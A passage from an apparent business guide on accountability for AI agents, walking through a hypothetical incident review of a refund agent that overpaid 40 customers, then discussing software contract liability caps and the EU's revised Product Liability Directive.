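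An approval record can show that a page was open for six minutes, but not that anyone read it. A record with that detail is still far better than one with only a name and a time. If the screen never showed the dangerous part of an action, the approver could not have found it by reading carefully.

Several sellers of identity software make similar recommendations. In *Identity and Accountability in the Age of AI Agents*, published by the password-manager company 1Password, Wang (2026) recommends knowing what an agent may do, which identity it is using and how to reconstruct events afterward. AWS lists unclear ownership among the problems that a partner's product addresses. These companies profit from concern about accountability, but a small company can start without their products by creating separate accounts for agents, saving session logs and listing each agent's owner.

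An agent's owner needs enough authority to prevent its failures. If Mira is listed as the owner but only another department can change the agent's permissions, the company has chosen her to take the blame for failures she can't prevent.

### An incident review from log to finding

Suppose the discount rule overcharged 300 of the shop's customers by €11 each. Mira asks the refund agent to prepare the repayments, and Jonas has to approve them. The next morning, the two of them and a colleague from another team review this log.

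| Time | Who or what | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Mira | Asks for an €11 refund for every customer the rule overcharged |
| 14:04 | Refund agent, for Mira | Opens the wiki page on refunds, last edited 14 months ago |
| 14:07 | Refund agent, for Mira | Prepares 300 refunds, €3,300 in total |
| 14:15 | Jonas | Approves after six minutes; the screen showed names, order numbers and amounts |
| 14:16 | Payment service | Pays all 300 refunds |
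| 16:40 | Customer service | Records a call from a customer who got €11 for an order already returned |

They first work out the loss. Forty of the 300 customers have returned their orders and received their full €90 back, so the shop has paid out €440 by mistake.

To find the causes, they change one condition at a time and ask whether the wrong refunds would still have gone out. Mira's instruction didn't exclude returned orders. The wiki page was older than the shop's returns system and didn't mention it. The approval screen didn't show which orders customers had returned. The payment service allowed refunds totaling €101 on an order the customer had paid €90 for. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the mistake, so calling it Mira's error or the agent's error would leave out most of the explanation.

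They then look at who was supposed to prevent it. Mira wrote the task and owns the agent, so she is answerable for the missing exception if she knew about the returns. Jonas was assigned to check the refunds, but the information he needed wasn't on the screen. The colleague who owned the wiki page had left, and management should have appointed a new owner. The developer responsible for payments had never been asked for a refund limit.

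To repair the mistake, Mira lists the 40 orders and corrects the accounts. The shop lets the customers keep the money and bears the €440 loss, because recovering €11 from each would cost more than it would bring in.

The review ends with three changes, each with an owner and a date:

- The payments developer will make the service reject refunds above the amount the customer paid, by Friday.
- Mira will add the return status to the approval screen within two weeks.
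- The head of customer service will take over the wiki page and correct it today.

The refund limit comes first on the list because it works regardless of what the agent has read or how tired Jonas is. The list leaves out "Jonas should be more careful" because more care would not have revealed the problem.

The finding could be different if the log showed that the screen had marked the 40 returned orders in red and Jonas had approved the refunds after two seconds. The group should then look at his workload. If he had three approvals to make that day, his manager should speak to him. If he had 90, the shop had given him a job that nobody could do properly, and it should reduce the number.

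### Contracts and the new European liability rules

The law mainly affects who pays. Contracts for business software commonly exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap liability for other losses, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the shop pays €1,000 a month for its agents and one of them causes a €60,000 loss, this cap would limit its claim to €12,000, even if it could prove the tool was defective. Before giving an agent access to a live system, the shop should read the cap, any exclusion for lost data and any clause that makes the customer responsible for checking output. It should also ask its insurer whether its policy covers damage caused by its own agents.

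The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. In some cases, courts may presume the defect or the causal link.

The directive will rarely help a company whose agent deletes its database. Only individuals can claim compensation, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for such purposes. It covers death, injury, damage to other property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A customer who paid €90 instead of €79 therefore has no claim under the directive, though the shop may owe the €11 under ordinary contract or consumer law.

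A software company is more likely to be sued under the directive than to sue under it. Suppose it sells an app for storing family photos, and a faulty update written by an agent destroys customers' pictures. Those customers may have a claim against the company as the manufacturer, whether a person or an agent wrote the update, and the company can't exclude that liability in its terms of use. It could try to recover what it pays them from the agent's vendor, but the liability cap in their contract may leave the company with most of the cost.
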